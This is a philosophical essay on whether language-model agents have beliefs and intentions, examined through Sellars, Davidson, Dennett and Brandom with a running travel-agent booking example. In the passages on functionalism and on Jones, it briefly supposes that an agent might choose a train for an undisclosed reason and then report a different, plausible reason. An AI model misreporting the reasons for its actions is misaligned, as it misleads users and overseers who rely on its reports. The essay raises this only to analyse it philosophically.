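# Attributing Beliefs and Intentions to Artificial Systems by Norms of Reason

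## What it is to attribute a belief or an intention

To attribute a belief to someone is to say how they take the world to be, and to attribute an intention is to say what they are set on doing. People often attribute both to each other and to animals, and lately to software. Philosophers disagree about what these attributions report. Many think they describe states inside a person that cause what the person does. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Robert Brandom have argued in different ways that attributing a belief or intention to someone also means holding them to standards of good reasoning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of test case for their arguments.

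Suppose a user asks a travel agent built on a language model to get her to Leeds in time for dinner. The agent finds a notice in the rail operator's timetable that the 18:10 is cancelled, books a seat on the 19:05 and tells her that it chose the later train "because the 18:10 is cancelled". She would naturally say that the agent believes the 18:10 is cancelled. What would make that true? Storing the notice isn't enough, since a departure board holds the same words and nobody thinks it has beliefs. Producing the sentence isn't enough either, since a recorded announcement does the same. But the agent also acted in a way that makes sense if the 18:10 is cancelled, which the board and the announcement cannot do. Most of the argument is about whether this is enough and, if it isn't, what is missing. The word "because" complicates the question, since it can name a cause of the booking or a reason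 that justifies it, and the user would expect a human travel agent to mean both.

Some of the later arguments depend on how engineers make such an agent. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, engineers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus of often trillions of words. The trained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, on sample conversations and on answers that human raters have ranked, turns it into a helpful assistant, and the most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers then connect the model to tools, such as a timetable search and a booking system, and to a memory that returns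 stored text to it. At every step the network converts the text so far into patterns of internal activity, and these into probabilities for the next token. The software usually draws from those probabilities, so the same request can get different replies. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that the agent only predicts tokens and therefore believes nothing. The inference ignores the later training and mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting it does not settle whether the agent has beliefs.

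### Intentional states and their content

Beliefs, hopes and fears are all about something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, and any state that has it an intentional state. The term is misleading, because intentionality has only a peripheral connection to ordinary intending, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). An intention to leave is an intentional state, but so is the belief that it is raining. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874, was puzzled that such states can be about things that do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but anyone can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. The agent's message about tonight's 18:10 is a mild case of the same thing, since that train will never run.

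The content of an intentional state is what the state is about or represents as being so. If the content is a whole proposition, the state is a propositional attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form, "S A that P", in which S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. The user may hope that the 18:10 is cancelled (she is running late), while her host fears it and the agent, perhaps, believes it. These are different attitudes with the same content. A German translation of the notice would express the same proposition in different words.

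Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. Someone who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for the planet Venus can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Likewise, the 18:10 might be the only evening train with a dining car, and the agent might avoid "the 18:10" yet recommend "the train with the dining car". Anyone who attributes a belief about that train to the agent has to choose one of several contents that fit the train, and the agent's behaviour may not make the choice easy.

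In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief, in the philosophers' sense, as the attitude of regarding something as true. People can believe something in this sense without thinking about it, as most people believe that they have heads. Desire differs from belief in what philosophers call direction of fit. Someone who believed the 18:10 was cancelled was mistaken if it runs after all. If the user wants to arrive by eight and doesn't, her desire is frustrated but not mistaken.

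Intention is harder to characterize. Several philosophers have tried to reduce it to desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman rejects this approach in *Two Faces of Intention*, arguing that "we are planning creatures" who often settle in advance what to do. A person can want to dine in Leeds and also want to stay at home, and believe both are possible, without having settled on either. In Bratman's later theory (1987), intentions are elements of partial plans and shape further reasoning about what to do. So if the travel agent intends to get the user to Leeds on the 19:05, then besides booking the train, it should look for a bus that meets it, avoid booking her on something else at 19:30, and reconsider the plan if the 19:05 is cancelled as well.

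The word "intention" also covers more than plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. An observer might accept that the agent booked the seat intentionally but doubt that it had any plan beyond the booking.

### What "norm" can mean

The claim that belief involves norms is easy to misread because "norm" has at least three meanings. It can mean a statistical regularity. If most passengers on a train line board the rear carriages, someone who boards at the front departs from the norm without doing anything wrong. David Lewis's account of convention also starts from regularities, specifically those that persist because past conformity gives people a reason to keep conforming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*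 (2009) observes that such a convention arguably doesn't require a prescription.

A norm can also be a rule that people can break. For example, passengers must hold a valid ticket, and the rule still applies to those who don't. A constitutive norm, by contrast, is a standard that a thing must be subject to, or largely meet, to be the kind of thing it is. Kicking a ball into a net counts as scoring a goal only when the rules of soccer apply.

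The last two meanings overlap. The ban on spearing an opponent with the stick is partly constitutive of ice hockey, yet players who spear each other are still playing ice hockey, which is why the referee penalises them. So something can be subject to standards without largely meeting them, and the difference matters for the travel agent. Suppose it reports that the 18:10 is cancelled and two messages later suggests that the user meet a friend off the 18:10. A single lapse is compatible with belief on either reading. But if its replies about the 18:10 bore no steady relation to each other, someone who thinks a believer must largely meet the standards of reasoning would stop attributing the belief to it. Someone who thinks a believer need only be subject to them would ask what, if anything, makes the agent answerable for the inconsistency.

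The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity distinguishes three ways a rule can be in force for someone. The person may be guided by it when acting, may accept it without always following it, or may be subject to it whatever their attitude, as citizens are subject to laws they have never heard of. Only the third would let a norm of reasoning apply to the travel agent without our first attributing some grasp of the norm to it.

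A more radical objection is that constitutive norms are not really norms. García-Carpintero, in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, attributes a version of it to Kevin Mulligan and to Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who hold that constitutive accounts of meaning are at odds with normative ones. On this view, a principle that fixes what counts as a belief does not prescribe anything, just as the definition of a triangle does not. This may well be right about some of the principles at issue. Those principles would then involve no "ought", but the question about machines would be no easier, because a system would still have to satisfy them to have beliefs.

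### Inner causes and standards of reasoning

Representationalists hold that having a belief requires an inner state that carries the belief's content and causes behaviour accordingly. Eric Schwitzgebel, who favours a rival view, concedes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that this is probably the dominant model. In Jerry Fodor's version, the inner state is a sentence in a "language of thought", and it counts as a belief if the mind can use it in relevant inferences and in working out means to ends. An exact copy of the cancellation notice in a log file that no process ever reads would therefore not be a belief of the travel agent. A state that shaped the choice of train, the message and the answers to later questions would be a serious candidate. It would not have to look like a sentence, since other representationalists compare beliefs to maps or to patterns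 of activity across a network.

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On this view, a belief can be realised in different materials, just as a hard drive can be plastic or steel, magnetic or optical, as long as it does a hard drive's job in a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief lists four causal relations that functionalists commonly treat as characteristic of belief. Looking at something in good conditions typically causes a belief that it is as it looks, and for the agent, receiving the notice is roughly like looking. Believing some premises typically causes belief in what plainly follows, in this case that nobody can board at 18:10. Believing that an action would bring about something one desires, with no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to act, and here the agent books the 19:05. When conditions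 favour sincerity, a belief typically leads to an assertion, which in the agent's case is the message it sends.

The agent seems to fit all four, but so far the only evidence is its outward behaviour. Functionalists care about what actually caused what, and a program that picked the 19:05 because it was cheaper, and wrote its explanation afterwards, could have sent the same message. The relation between belief and action also involves desire, so anyone who credits the agent with a belief on these grounds must also credit it with something like a desire to get the user to dinner, which is a larger claim than the user had in mind.

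Nick Zangwill gives a normative account of belief. He holds that it is part of the essence of belief that someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, *should* believe Q. The functionalist says instead that the first two beliefs *typically cause* the third. Suppose the agent reports the cancellation but fails to conclude that the user's seat reservation on the 18:10 is now useless. For the functionalist, this is an exception to a generalisation, and enough exceptions would show that the state was never a belief. For Zangwill, the agent has violated a standard that is part of what belief is. Nishi Shah and David Velleman make a similar claim about truth. They hold that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as correct only if its content is true.

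Opponents reply that the "should" comes from people's practical interest in having true beliefs, since false ones make them miss trains. Truth can then be valuable without any norm being part of the nature of belief. The reply has some force for the travel agent, since its maker and users have obvious reasons to want accurate statements from it. They would be justified in being annoyed by a false one even if the travel agent believed nothing.

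Philosophers on the normative side also disagree about the role that standards of reasoning play in attributing beliefs and intentions. Davidson and Dennett are interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a largely rational holder of them explains its behaviour well. They therefore look at how well the agent's conduct fits the standards. Sellars wrote of a "space of reasons", the network of justification in which we place a state when we call it knowledge, and Brandom built on the idea. On this approach, it matters whether the agent is accountable to the standards, so that someone can properly ask it to justify what it has told the user and hold it to its answer.

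The inner-cause view and the normative view can be combined. Fodor was both a representationalist and a functionalist, and Dennett's interpretationism is also compatible with functionalism. The bare claim that belief is subject to norms states only one necessary condition for belief, so a representationalist can accept it, and some may have to. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. To make room for error, most naturalistic theorists appeal to what the state is *supposed* to respond to, given the history of evolution or learning that produced it. This brings in a standard, but a thin one, since a heart can also fail to do what it is supposed to do without reasoning badly.

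A few philosophers, eliminativists such as Paul Churchland, have argued that belief is the posit of a false folk theory and that, strictly speaking, no one believes anything. On this view, neither the user nor her travel agent has beliefs. Fictionalists about language models make a narrower claim, that talk of an artificial agent's beliefs is a useful pretence.

Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it has beliefs, at least on some accounts of belief. Millière and Buckner point out that even if systems of this kind have some limited agency, it does not follow that they are conscious. They see a consensus forming among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models probably aren't conscious, although 67% of American adults in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. But Declan Smithies argues that to believe something just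 is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it, so anyone who agrees with him and doubts that machines are conscious will also doubt that they have beliefs. Sellars, Davidson, Dennett and Brandom do not define belief by how it feels, so we can apply their accounts to the travel agent without first deciding whether it feels anything.

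## Sellars on thought and the space of reasons

The phrase "space of reasons" comes from three lectures that Wilfrid Sellars gave in London in 1956 and published the same year as *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. Tyler Burge has called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. Sellars writes that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims or can justify them, rather than giving an empirical description of it.

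Suppose the user tells a friend that her host in Leeds knows the 18:10 is cancelled. She treats his word as good and expects him to be able to back it up if asked ("I rang the station"), which is more than crediting him with a state that the cancellation caused. Sellars thinks that no account of what goes on inside the host, however detailed, could replace this. He compares the attempt to analyse facts about knowledge into facts of other kinds with the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining goodness as a natural property such as pleasure.

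### The given

The sentence about the space of reasons is part of Sellars's attack on an old picture of knowledge. On this picture, most of what people know rests on other things they know, and the chain ends in knowledge that rests on nothing else. The user knows that her train is cancelled because she read a notice, and she knows what the notice says because of how it looked to her. On this picture, she knows how it looked simply by having the experience. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, philosophers from Descartes onwards often held that sensing a red patch is enough for knowing that one senses it. Sellars calls whatever is supposed to provide this foundation "the given", and he calls the belief that anything provides it the Myth of the Given.

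*Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* identifies two demands on such foundations. They must be independent of all other knowledge, and they must be able to support it. Sellars's case that nothing can meet both demands comes to this:

1. If something is given, a person can have it without knowing anything else.
2. It must also support the person's other knowledge by giving her a reason for further beliefs.
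3. Only a state in which she takes something to be so can give her a reason for a belief.
4. To take something to be so, she must classify it, which requires concepts, and nobody has a concept without knowing a good many other things.
5. A state in which she takes something to be so is therefore not independent, and any other state cannot support her knowledge. So nothing is given.

Sellars doesn't set out the argument in this form, but he defends both steps that a critic is likely to question. He begins with theorists who held that we sense "sense data", such as a patch of red in the visual field. A patch is a particular thing, but what people know are facts, such as that the patch is red. So the theorist must say either that sensing is not yet knowing or that we sense facts rather than particular things.

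Some theorists tried to avoid the choice by saying that sensing a red patch just is knowing, without inference, that it is red. Sellars replies that they also believe that nobody has to learn to sense, since a newborn baby does it, and that most of them believe people do have to learn to classify things, as red or as anything else. These three beliefs are inconsistent. If sensing red includes knowing that something is red, and sensing needs no learning, then classifying something as red needs no learning either. A theorist who denies that sensing is unlearned separates sense data from ordinary sensations such as tickles and itches. One who says that classifying is unlearned abandons what most empiricists have thought about concepts. Sellars himself rejects the idea that sensing is a kind of knowing. He says that a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything is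 red or triangular.

This would not have troubled Descartes much. He held that God equips the mind with its basic concepts, so he could accept that some classifying is unlearned. Against him, Sellars needs the stronger claim that having a concept involves knowing other things, and he argues for it by asking what it takes for the remark "This is green" to express knowledge. A reliable tendency to make the remark in front of green things isn't enough, since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings. Reliability does give the remark a kind of authority, because other people can infer from it that something green is there. But Sellars adds that the speaker must recognize this authority herself. She has to know the general fact that her saying "This is green" in normal light is a reliable sign of something green, so even the simplest observation depends on general knowledge.

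This seems to lead to a regress. The speaker could only have learned that her remarks are reliable from earlier observations, which would have required the same general knowledge, and so on back to infancy. Sellars answers with the sentence about the space of reasons. To say that she knows is to say where she stands now in the practice of giving reasons. She must now remember, and be able to cite, past cases in which she said "green" and the thing was green. It doesn't follow that she *knew* these things as a child, when she had only verbal habits that looked like knowledge.

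The reply removes the regress, but it depends on requiring her to recognize her own reliability, which is the most contestable part of the argument. To many people, a two-year-old who says "dog" when and only when there is a dog seems to know that one is there. Someone who thinks reliability is enough for knowledge will accept much of what Sellars says about learning and still reject his conclusion.

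Sellars keeps part of the idea that knowledge has a foundation. He accepts that other empirical claims rest on observation reports, but adds that these reports also rest on other claims, in a different way. In his view, science is rational because it corrects itself and can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once".

Behind all this is a view of awareness that Sellars calls "psychological nominalism", which holds that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair". On this view, a child learning her first language has sensations and responds to things, but she does not notice that they are red, or alike, until she has the concepts. Philosophers tend instead to picture her as someone lost in a strange forest at night, who dimly makes out the trees and only lacks words for them. Sellars rejects this picture because he thinks that noticing a sort of thing already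 requires having the concept of it, so noticing cannot explain how she got the concept.

### What a statement of meaning does

If words do not get their meaning by being attached to things the speaker already notices, we need another account of how they get it. Sellars considers the sentence "'Rot' means red", said of the German word. It looks like "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which states a relation between two things. Read this way, it relates a word to a colour, and the obvious relation is association, since German speakers tend to say "rot" when they see red things. Sellars agrees that "rot" could not mean red without some such association, but he denies that the sentence states it.

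The sentence "'Und' means and" shows why. There is no object called Conjunction for "und" to be associated with, but "means" has the same sense here as in the sentence about "rot". He argues that both sentences tell an English speaker that a German word plays the same role in German as a familiar word plays in English, and that they do so by displaying the English word as a sample. Someone who couldn't use the word "red" would learn very little from being told that "rot" means red.

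Sellars later introduced a notation for this, called dot quotes. Putting a word between dots makes a common noun that applies to anything, in any language, that plays the same role as the word does in ours, or a relevantly similar one. The German "rot" is a •red•, and so is the French "rouge". The noun works rather like "pawn", which applies to pieces of wood, ivory or plastic because of how the rules let players move them. The definition of •red• doesn't limit it to sounds and ink, so a thought can be a •red• too. The title of Sellars's paper *Meaning as functional classification* (1974) names this view. Davidson instead gives the meaning of a sentence by stating when it is true, as Gauker explains in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (2025).

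The role of "red" includes calling red things red in ordinary circumstances and inferring that they are coloured. The role is normative because a speaker can get it wrong. A person who looks at snow in daylight and calls it red has made a mistake, however often she does it. Sellars allows that a statement about meaning *implies* something about causes and effects. If "Es regnet" means that it is raining, then the causes and effects of Germans saying it must be roughly similar to those of English speakers saying "It is raining". But the statement about meaning is not shorthand for a report of these causes and effects, just as calling a piece of wood a pawn is not shorthand for a prediction of where it will go.

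### The myth of Jones

Without the given, it is hard to explain how people know their own thoughts. To be aware of a thought as a thought, a person needs the concept of a thought. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a child can learn the concept of a cow because an adult can point at cows. Nobody can point at the child's thoughts, and on Sellars's view she can't get the concept by noticing them, because noticing them would require the concept. Sellars answers this puzzle with a story he calls a piece of "anthropological science fiction".

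The story begins with people who talk only about public things. Sellars calls their language "Rylean" after Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who treated talk of the mind as talk about how people behave and would behave. They can describe objects in space, combine statements with "and", "not" and "all", and say what would happen if something else happened. They have no words for thoughts or feelings. If one of them takes an umbrella, the others can say that she took it and that she would have left it behind in good weather, but they can't say that she thought it would rain.

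Next they learn to say what an utterance means, what it is about (the river, for example), and whether it is true. The most distinctive thing about a thought is that it is about something, so they now have much of what we use to describe minds, but they still apply it only to speech.

Sellars then gives them the ability to build theories, that is, to explain what they can observe by positing things they can't. His example is the theory that explains how gases behave by supposing that they consist of molecules. Theorists usually start from a model, something familiar that the unobserved things are supposed to resemble, and add a commentary that limits the resemblance. For instance, they might model molecules as tiny balls but add that molecules have no colour.

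Sellars now introduces a genius called Jones, who notices that people often act intelligently while talking their actions through, and just as intelligently when they are silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone replacing a kitchen tap, who occasionally reads out an instruction or announces the next step but otherwise works in silence. Jones proposes that in both cases inner episodes, which he calls thoughts, cause the intelligent behaviour, and that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with them. On his account, when a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the thought rather than the remark causes the eating, given the hunger.

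Jones models thoughts on acts of speaking. He carries over the features that the semantic vocabulary describes, so a thought means something, is about something and can be true or false. It also stands in the same logical relations as the corresponding utterance. If "The river is frozen" supports "We can't wash there today", then the thought that the river is frozen supports the thought that we can't wash there today. He leaves out the physical side of speaking, so a thought makes no sound and involves no hidden tongue. A thought isn't the same as words running through someone's head either, since Jones does not yet have the concept of a mental image. He also leaves open what thoughts are made of, just as a chemist can have a good theory of compounds before anyone knows how it fits with electricity.

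So far the theory gives people a way to explain each other's behaviour. Tom can conclude from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking it will rain, and Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. But Jones also trains Dick, applauding when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour bears this out, and frowning when it doesn't. In time Dick gets these statements right without observing his own behaviour. People now have what philosophers call privileged access to their own thoughts, since each can report them in a way that nobody else can. This access is limited, because Dick can still be wrong and his behaviour remains evidence about what he thinks.

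In the second part of the story, Jones posits sensations, which he models on coloured shapes rather than speech. An impression of a red triangle is a state of a person that is similar in some respects to a red triangular wafer, though it is neither red nor triangular. Sellars keeps the two theories apart because thoughts have the kind of content that sentences have, and sensations, on his account, do not. His theory of thought therefore does not require thoughts to feel like anything.

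### Real episodes, classified by role

As the myth of Jones shows, Sellars holds that thoughts are real events inside people and that they cause what people say and do. He accepts that science has the last word in describing and explaining the world, and he even mentions the possibility that thoughts will turn out to be complex events in the cerebral cortex "functioning along the lines of a calculating machine". Attributing a thought to someone is therefore more than approving of what she says or holding her responsible for it, although the phrase "space of reasons" sometimes leads readers to think that Sellars replaced mechanisms with norms.

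Norms are involved when we say *which* thought an episode is. Suppose that an event in the host's brain is his thought that the 18:10 is cancelled. It is that thought because it has, in his thinking, the role that the sentence "The 18:10 is cancelled" has in English. Its electrical and chemical properties do not make it that thought, and a physically different event might be the same thought in someone else. Similarly, a signature on a cheque is ink with an ordinary physical history, and without the ink there would be no payment, but a chemist could not tell by analysing the ink that the signature was an order to pay rather than an autograph.

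An attribution of thought can therefore fail because no inner episode causes the behaviour, or because the episode that causes it does not have the role in question. The representationalists of the previous section would agree with Sellars that a belief requires an inner cause of behaviour, but they would disagree with him if they held that this cause has its content independently of any standard for using it correctly.

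Sellars also differs from the behaviourists, although he calls Jones one. Philosophical behaviourists held that words like "thinking" can be defined in terms of behaviour. Sellars suspects that such definitions are circular, because when we try to explain what makes unusual behaviour intelligent, we usually end up mentioning thought. Jones uses behaviour only as evidence. His concept of a thought is no more definable in terms of behaviour than the concept of a molecule is definable in terms of the pressure and volume of a gas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory of thinking "proto-functionalist", which is fair as long as "function" includes what an episode ought to lead to as well as what it usually leads to.

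### Does speech get its meaning from thought?

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that Sellars had the relation between thought and language backwards. *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* starts from Brentano's claim that only the mental has intentionality. If that is right, then words, which are only marks and noises, can be about something only because of the minds that use them. Chisholm and Sellars argued about this in letters published in 1957. Chisholm restated his side in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), arguing that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

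Sellars can accept much of this. He agrees that inner thoughts cause meaningful speech and that speech expresses them. But he distinguishes the order of being, in which thoughts come first, from the order of conceiving, in which speech does. We understand what it is for a thought to mean something by extending to it what we already say about utterances. Similarly, a student may come to understand molecules by thinking of billiard balls, although billiard balls consist of molecules. So the fact that thoughts explain speech doesn't imply that we have to start from thoughts to explain what "meaning" is.

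Chisholm thinks that neither side can prove its case directly, so philosophers should develop both approaches and see which gives the simpler system of concepts. His own approach starts from three undefined mental notions: attributing, considering and endeavouring. On this approach, to believe something is basically to attribute a property to oneself. If I believe that the person across the street is married, I attribute to myself the property of living across the street from someone who is married. Chisholm then tries to define the sense and reference of words from these notions, without appealing to inner speech or an inner language.

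Chisholm's system is economical, but he assumes that a believer can grasp properties. According to psychological nominalism, no one can do this without having learned a language, so Sellars could fairly say that Chisholm has assumed the ability he wants to explain. Chisholm could answer that every theory has to start somewhere, and that Sellars also leaves a notion undefined, the role of a word. I think it is still open which starting point is better, though only Sellars's offers any account of how people come to have concepts.

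Another difficulty for Sellars is whether there could be people like his Ryleans, who talk fluently about the physical world, and even discuss what their remarks mean and imply, but have no idea that anyone thinks or feels. Ausonio Marras argued that the situation is incoherent. Chisholm, and later Timm Triplett, thought it too implausible to take seriously. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* replies that Sellars does not have to show that anything like this ever happened. His Cartesian opponents hold that we *must* get our concepts of mental states either innately or directly from having those states, so one coherent alternative is enough to refute their claim.

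This is a good but incomplete reply to the charge of implausibility because, according to the same work, the story needs "some empirical plausibility" as well as coherence. A defender could not get that plausibility from the research Sellars's approach has inspired on the idea that young children acquire something like a theory of other people's minds. Children learn from adults who already talk about thoughts, so studying them could not show that a whole community might have done without the idea of thoughts.

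The charge of incoherence is more serious, and I think it depends on the dispute with Chisholm. The doubtful stage is the one at which the Ryleans talk about meaning but not about thought. If saying what an utterance means is saying what thought it expresses, this stage is impossible and the story is incoherent. But if it is classifying the utterance by its role, as Sellars holds, the Ryleans can talk about meaning without talking about thought. They would need to notice what people say in which circumstances, what they infer from it and what they count as a mistake, all of which is public.

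### What Jones could say of the travel agent

The travel agent looks up the timetable and books the 19:05 without comment, and only then messages the user with its reason. Jones would find this puzzle familiar, because the agent behaves as sensibly when it is silent as when it uses words. He might well posit an inner episode, modelled on the sentence "The 18:10 is cancelled", that caused both the booking and the message.

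He would be making a claim about what happens inside the agent, and it could be false. If the software picked the 19:05 for its price, no such episode led to the booking, however good the explanation. The intermediate steps that some agents write out are text, so even when the user can't see them, they are closer to thinking out loud than to the inner speech in Jones's theory. Jones would ask what lies behind them, just as he asked what lies behind Dick's remarks.

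The word "because" in the message raises the question of self-report. Dick can speak with some authority about his own thoughts because Jones trained him to say "I am thinking that it will rain" when other evidence showed that he was. Developers also shape an assistant's statements through approval and disapproval, by having human raters rank its answers. But the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or looks right, and seldom have independent evidence of what led the system to give it. Such training could produce fluent statements about reasons that are not reliably connected to the episodes that caused the booking. To give the agent anything like Dick's authority, someone would have to check its reports against independent evidence of what caused its actions and train it on the results.

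Even if there is an inner episode of the right sort, Jones still has to classify it by asking whether it has the role of an English speaker's thought that the 18:10 is cancelled. It has some of that role, since it arises when the operator posts a cancellation and leads the agent to avoid the 18:10 and perhaps to tell the user that her seat reservation is useless. But Sellars thought that "red" could not mean red unless speakers responded to red things, and the agent has never responded to a train, only to text about trains. This need not disqualify the episode, because dot quotes require a relevantly similar role, not an identical one. A blind clerk in a distant call centre also depends on what others report about the trains, although he learned the word "train" among people who use trains.

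According to Sellars's psychological nominalism, nobody has concepts before language. He therefore could not deny that the agent has thoughts on the familiar ground that thought must come before language and the agent started with text. Before crediting it with *knowing* that the train is cancelled, he would also ask whether it recognizes the operator's notices as reliable and can say why. The agent would no doubt produce a suitable sentence if the user asked. But a role in Sellars's sense includes standards of correct use, and a system might produce all the right sentences because it learned the patterns of people who follow those standards, without following any standard itself.

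## Following a rule and merely conforming to one

A visitor to London may stand on the right of an escalator because the handrail is cleaner there. She conforms to the local rule but doesn't follow it, since following it would mean standing there because of the rule. The difference matters to Sellars, who holds that a word or thought gets its content from a role that includes standards of correct use. But it is hard to say what it takes to act "because of the rule", and two obvious answers fail.

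One answer is that a follower has the rule in mind and applies it. But people can misapply a rule, and "Stand on the right" does not settle whether it covers moving walkways. If the visitor needs a second rule for applying the first, she will need a third for applying the second, and so on without end. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it.

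Sellars begins "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) with a version of this regress for language. Suppose that learning a language is learning to obey rules for using its words. To obey a rule, a learner has to understand it, and for that she needs a language. If this is the language she is learning, she already knows what she is trying to learn. If it is another language, she must have learned that one by obeying rules too, and the same problem arises again, so nobody could ever learn a first language.

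The opposite answer is that following a rule is just behaving regularly. This stops the regress, but now nothing counts as a mistake, because any behaviour fits many regularities. A visitor who stands on the right of nine escalators and on the left of the tenth has departed from "always on the right" but kept to "on the right, except on the tenth". We cannot work out from where she stood which of these she ought to have kept to. Brandom later named the earlier mistaken answer regulism and this one regularism.

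### Patterns that training produces

Sellars looks for behaviour that occurs because of a pattern the creature does not have in mind. His 1954 example is the dance of a bee returning from a clover field. Each turn and wiggle occurs because it belongs to the dance, yet the bee has no plan of the dance. Bees wired to produce the whole pattern were more likely to survive, so the pattern helps explain why today's bees make each movement.

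Sellars calls this pattern-governed behaviour. In people it comes largely from training, and in bees from natural selection. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 definition in full: the behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to deviate, not because anyone producing it intends the pattern. Sellars distinguishes obeying a rule from conforming to it, and he thinks that mature speakers do obey some rules, though they could not have begun by doing so. Auerbach therefore goes too far in taking the main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality.

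Sellars's "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969) distinguishes rules of action from rules of criticism. A rule of action specifies what someone ought to do in certain circumstances, and only a person who understands the circumstances and the action can follow it. A rule of criticism specifies how something ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, although it understands nothing and can't obey anyone. Rules of criticism also apply to people, who ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved even though feeling sympathy is not an action.

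A rule of criticism usually implies that somebody ought to do something. If a clock ought to strike on the hour, its owner ought to have it repaired when it doesn't. Similarly, a child ought to be disposed to respond to red apples with "red" rather than "green". She doesn't need to know this, because her parents know it and smile or correct her accordingly. She conforms to a rule of criticism because they follow a rule of action. Later she learns to talk about words, corrects other people and herself, and can train children of her own.

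The child needs no prior language to begin, so the regress of 1954 does not arise for her. She can also make mistakes, because the standard is not just a summary of what she does. But the first trainers are a problem, because trainers need concepts, and on Sellars's view people get concepts by learning a language from trainers. His example of the bees suggests that the earliest patterns of speech arose and spread before anyone understood a rule. In that case, either these patterns were not yet subject to a standard, or there can be standards without trainers. Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars, takes the second option. According to O'Shea's *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* (2012), she locates a possible "crack" in Sellars's system in his treatment of linguistic rules.

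### Into language, within it and out of it

Sellars thinks the rules of a language govern three kinds of transition. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) sets them out as follows.

| Transition | From and to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language entry | world to language | seeing a red apple and thinking "This apple is red" |
| Intra-linguistic | language to language | inferring "It conducts electricity" from "It is copper" |
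| Language exit | language to world | deciding "I'll answer the phone" and answering it |

In an entry, the speaker starts from an apple rather than a premise, so an entry is not an inference. It still depends on inference, because inferences are part of the role of "red".

Inferences alone would connect words only with other words. In *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, Sachs (2021) reads Sellars as addressing this problem in "Language, Rules, and Behavior", an essay first published in 1950. Sellars distinguishes symbols that we manipulate freely under rules, as in mathematics, from habitual responses tied to the surroundings. He argues that some events inside a person must belong to both systems. Otherwise, Sachs explains, reasoning could not affect what people see or do, and people could not learn to reason by watching and copying others.

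Gauker complains, fairly, that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. A transition might be an event in one person's head, a step that a speaker is allowed to take, or a pattern across a community. O'Shea calls the transitions "semantic rule-uniformities", a name that covers both a rule and the regularity that results when people enforce it. Sellars probably meant both, but that leaves open how much regularity a rule needs to be in force.

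The travel agent fits some parts of the scheme better than others. It makes something like an intra-linguistic transition when it moves from the cancellation to the conclusion that nobody can board at 18:10, and something like an exit when it books the 19:05, since the booking takes a seat away from other passengers. An entry is harder to find, because the agent responds only to text about trains. A travel agent with access to the station's cameras would come closer to making one.

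### Sellars's robot

Sellars discussed a machine that does have entries of a sort. In "Being and Being Known" (1960) he imagines an "anthropoid robot of the future". Sachs quotes the passage and connects it with cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. The robot emits high-frequency radiation and picks up the reflections, which carry the structure of its surroundings and its own body. As it wanders, it records "observations" on a tape, adds deductive and inductive "inferences", and guides its "conduct" by applying wired-in "resolutions". It becomes better and better adjusted to its environment. Sellars puts most of the mental words in quotation marks. He remarks that if we allowed ourselves to talk about the robot in human terms, we would say that it knows more and more facts.

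Sellars holds that the robot's records *picture* its surroundings. Picturing is a relation between physical things. The arrangement of the marks on the tape corresponds systematically to the arrangement of objects around the robot, because the objects affect the marks and the marks steer the robot. Sellars compares this with a gramophone record, whose grooves correspond to the music only because machines cut records from sounds and play sounds from records. Marks of the same shape would picture nothing if no such process had produced them or could use them.

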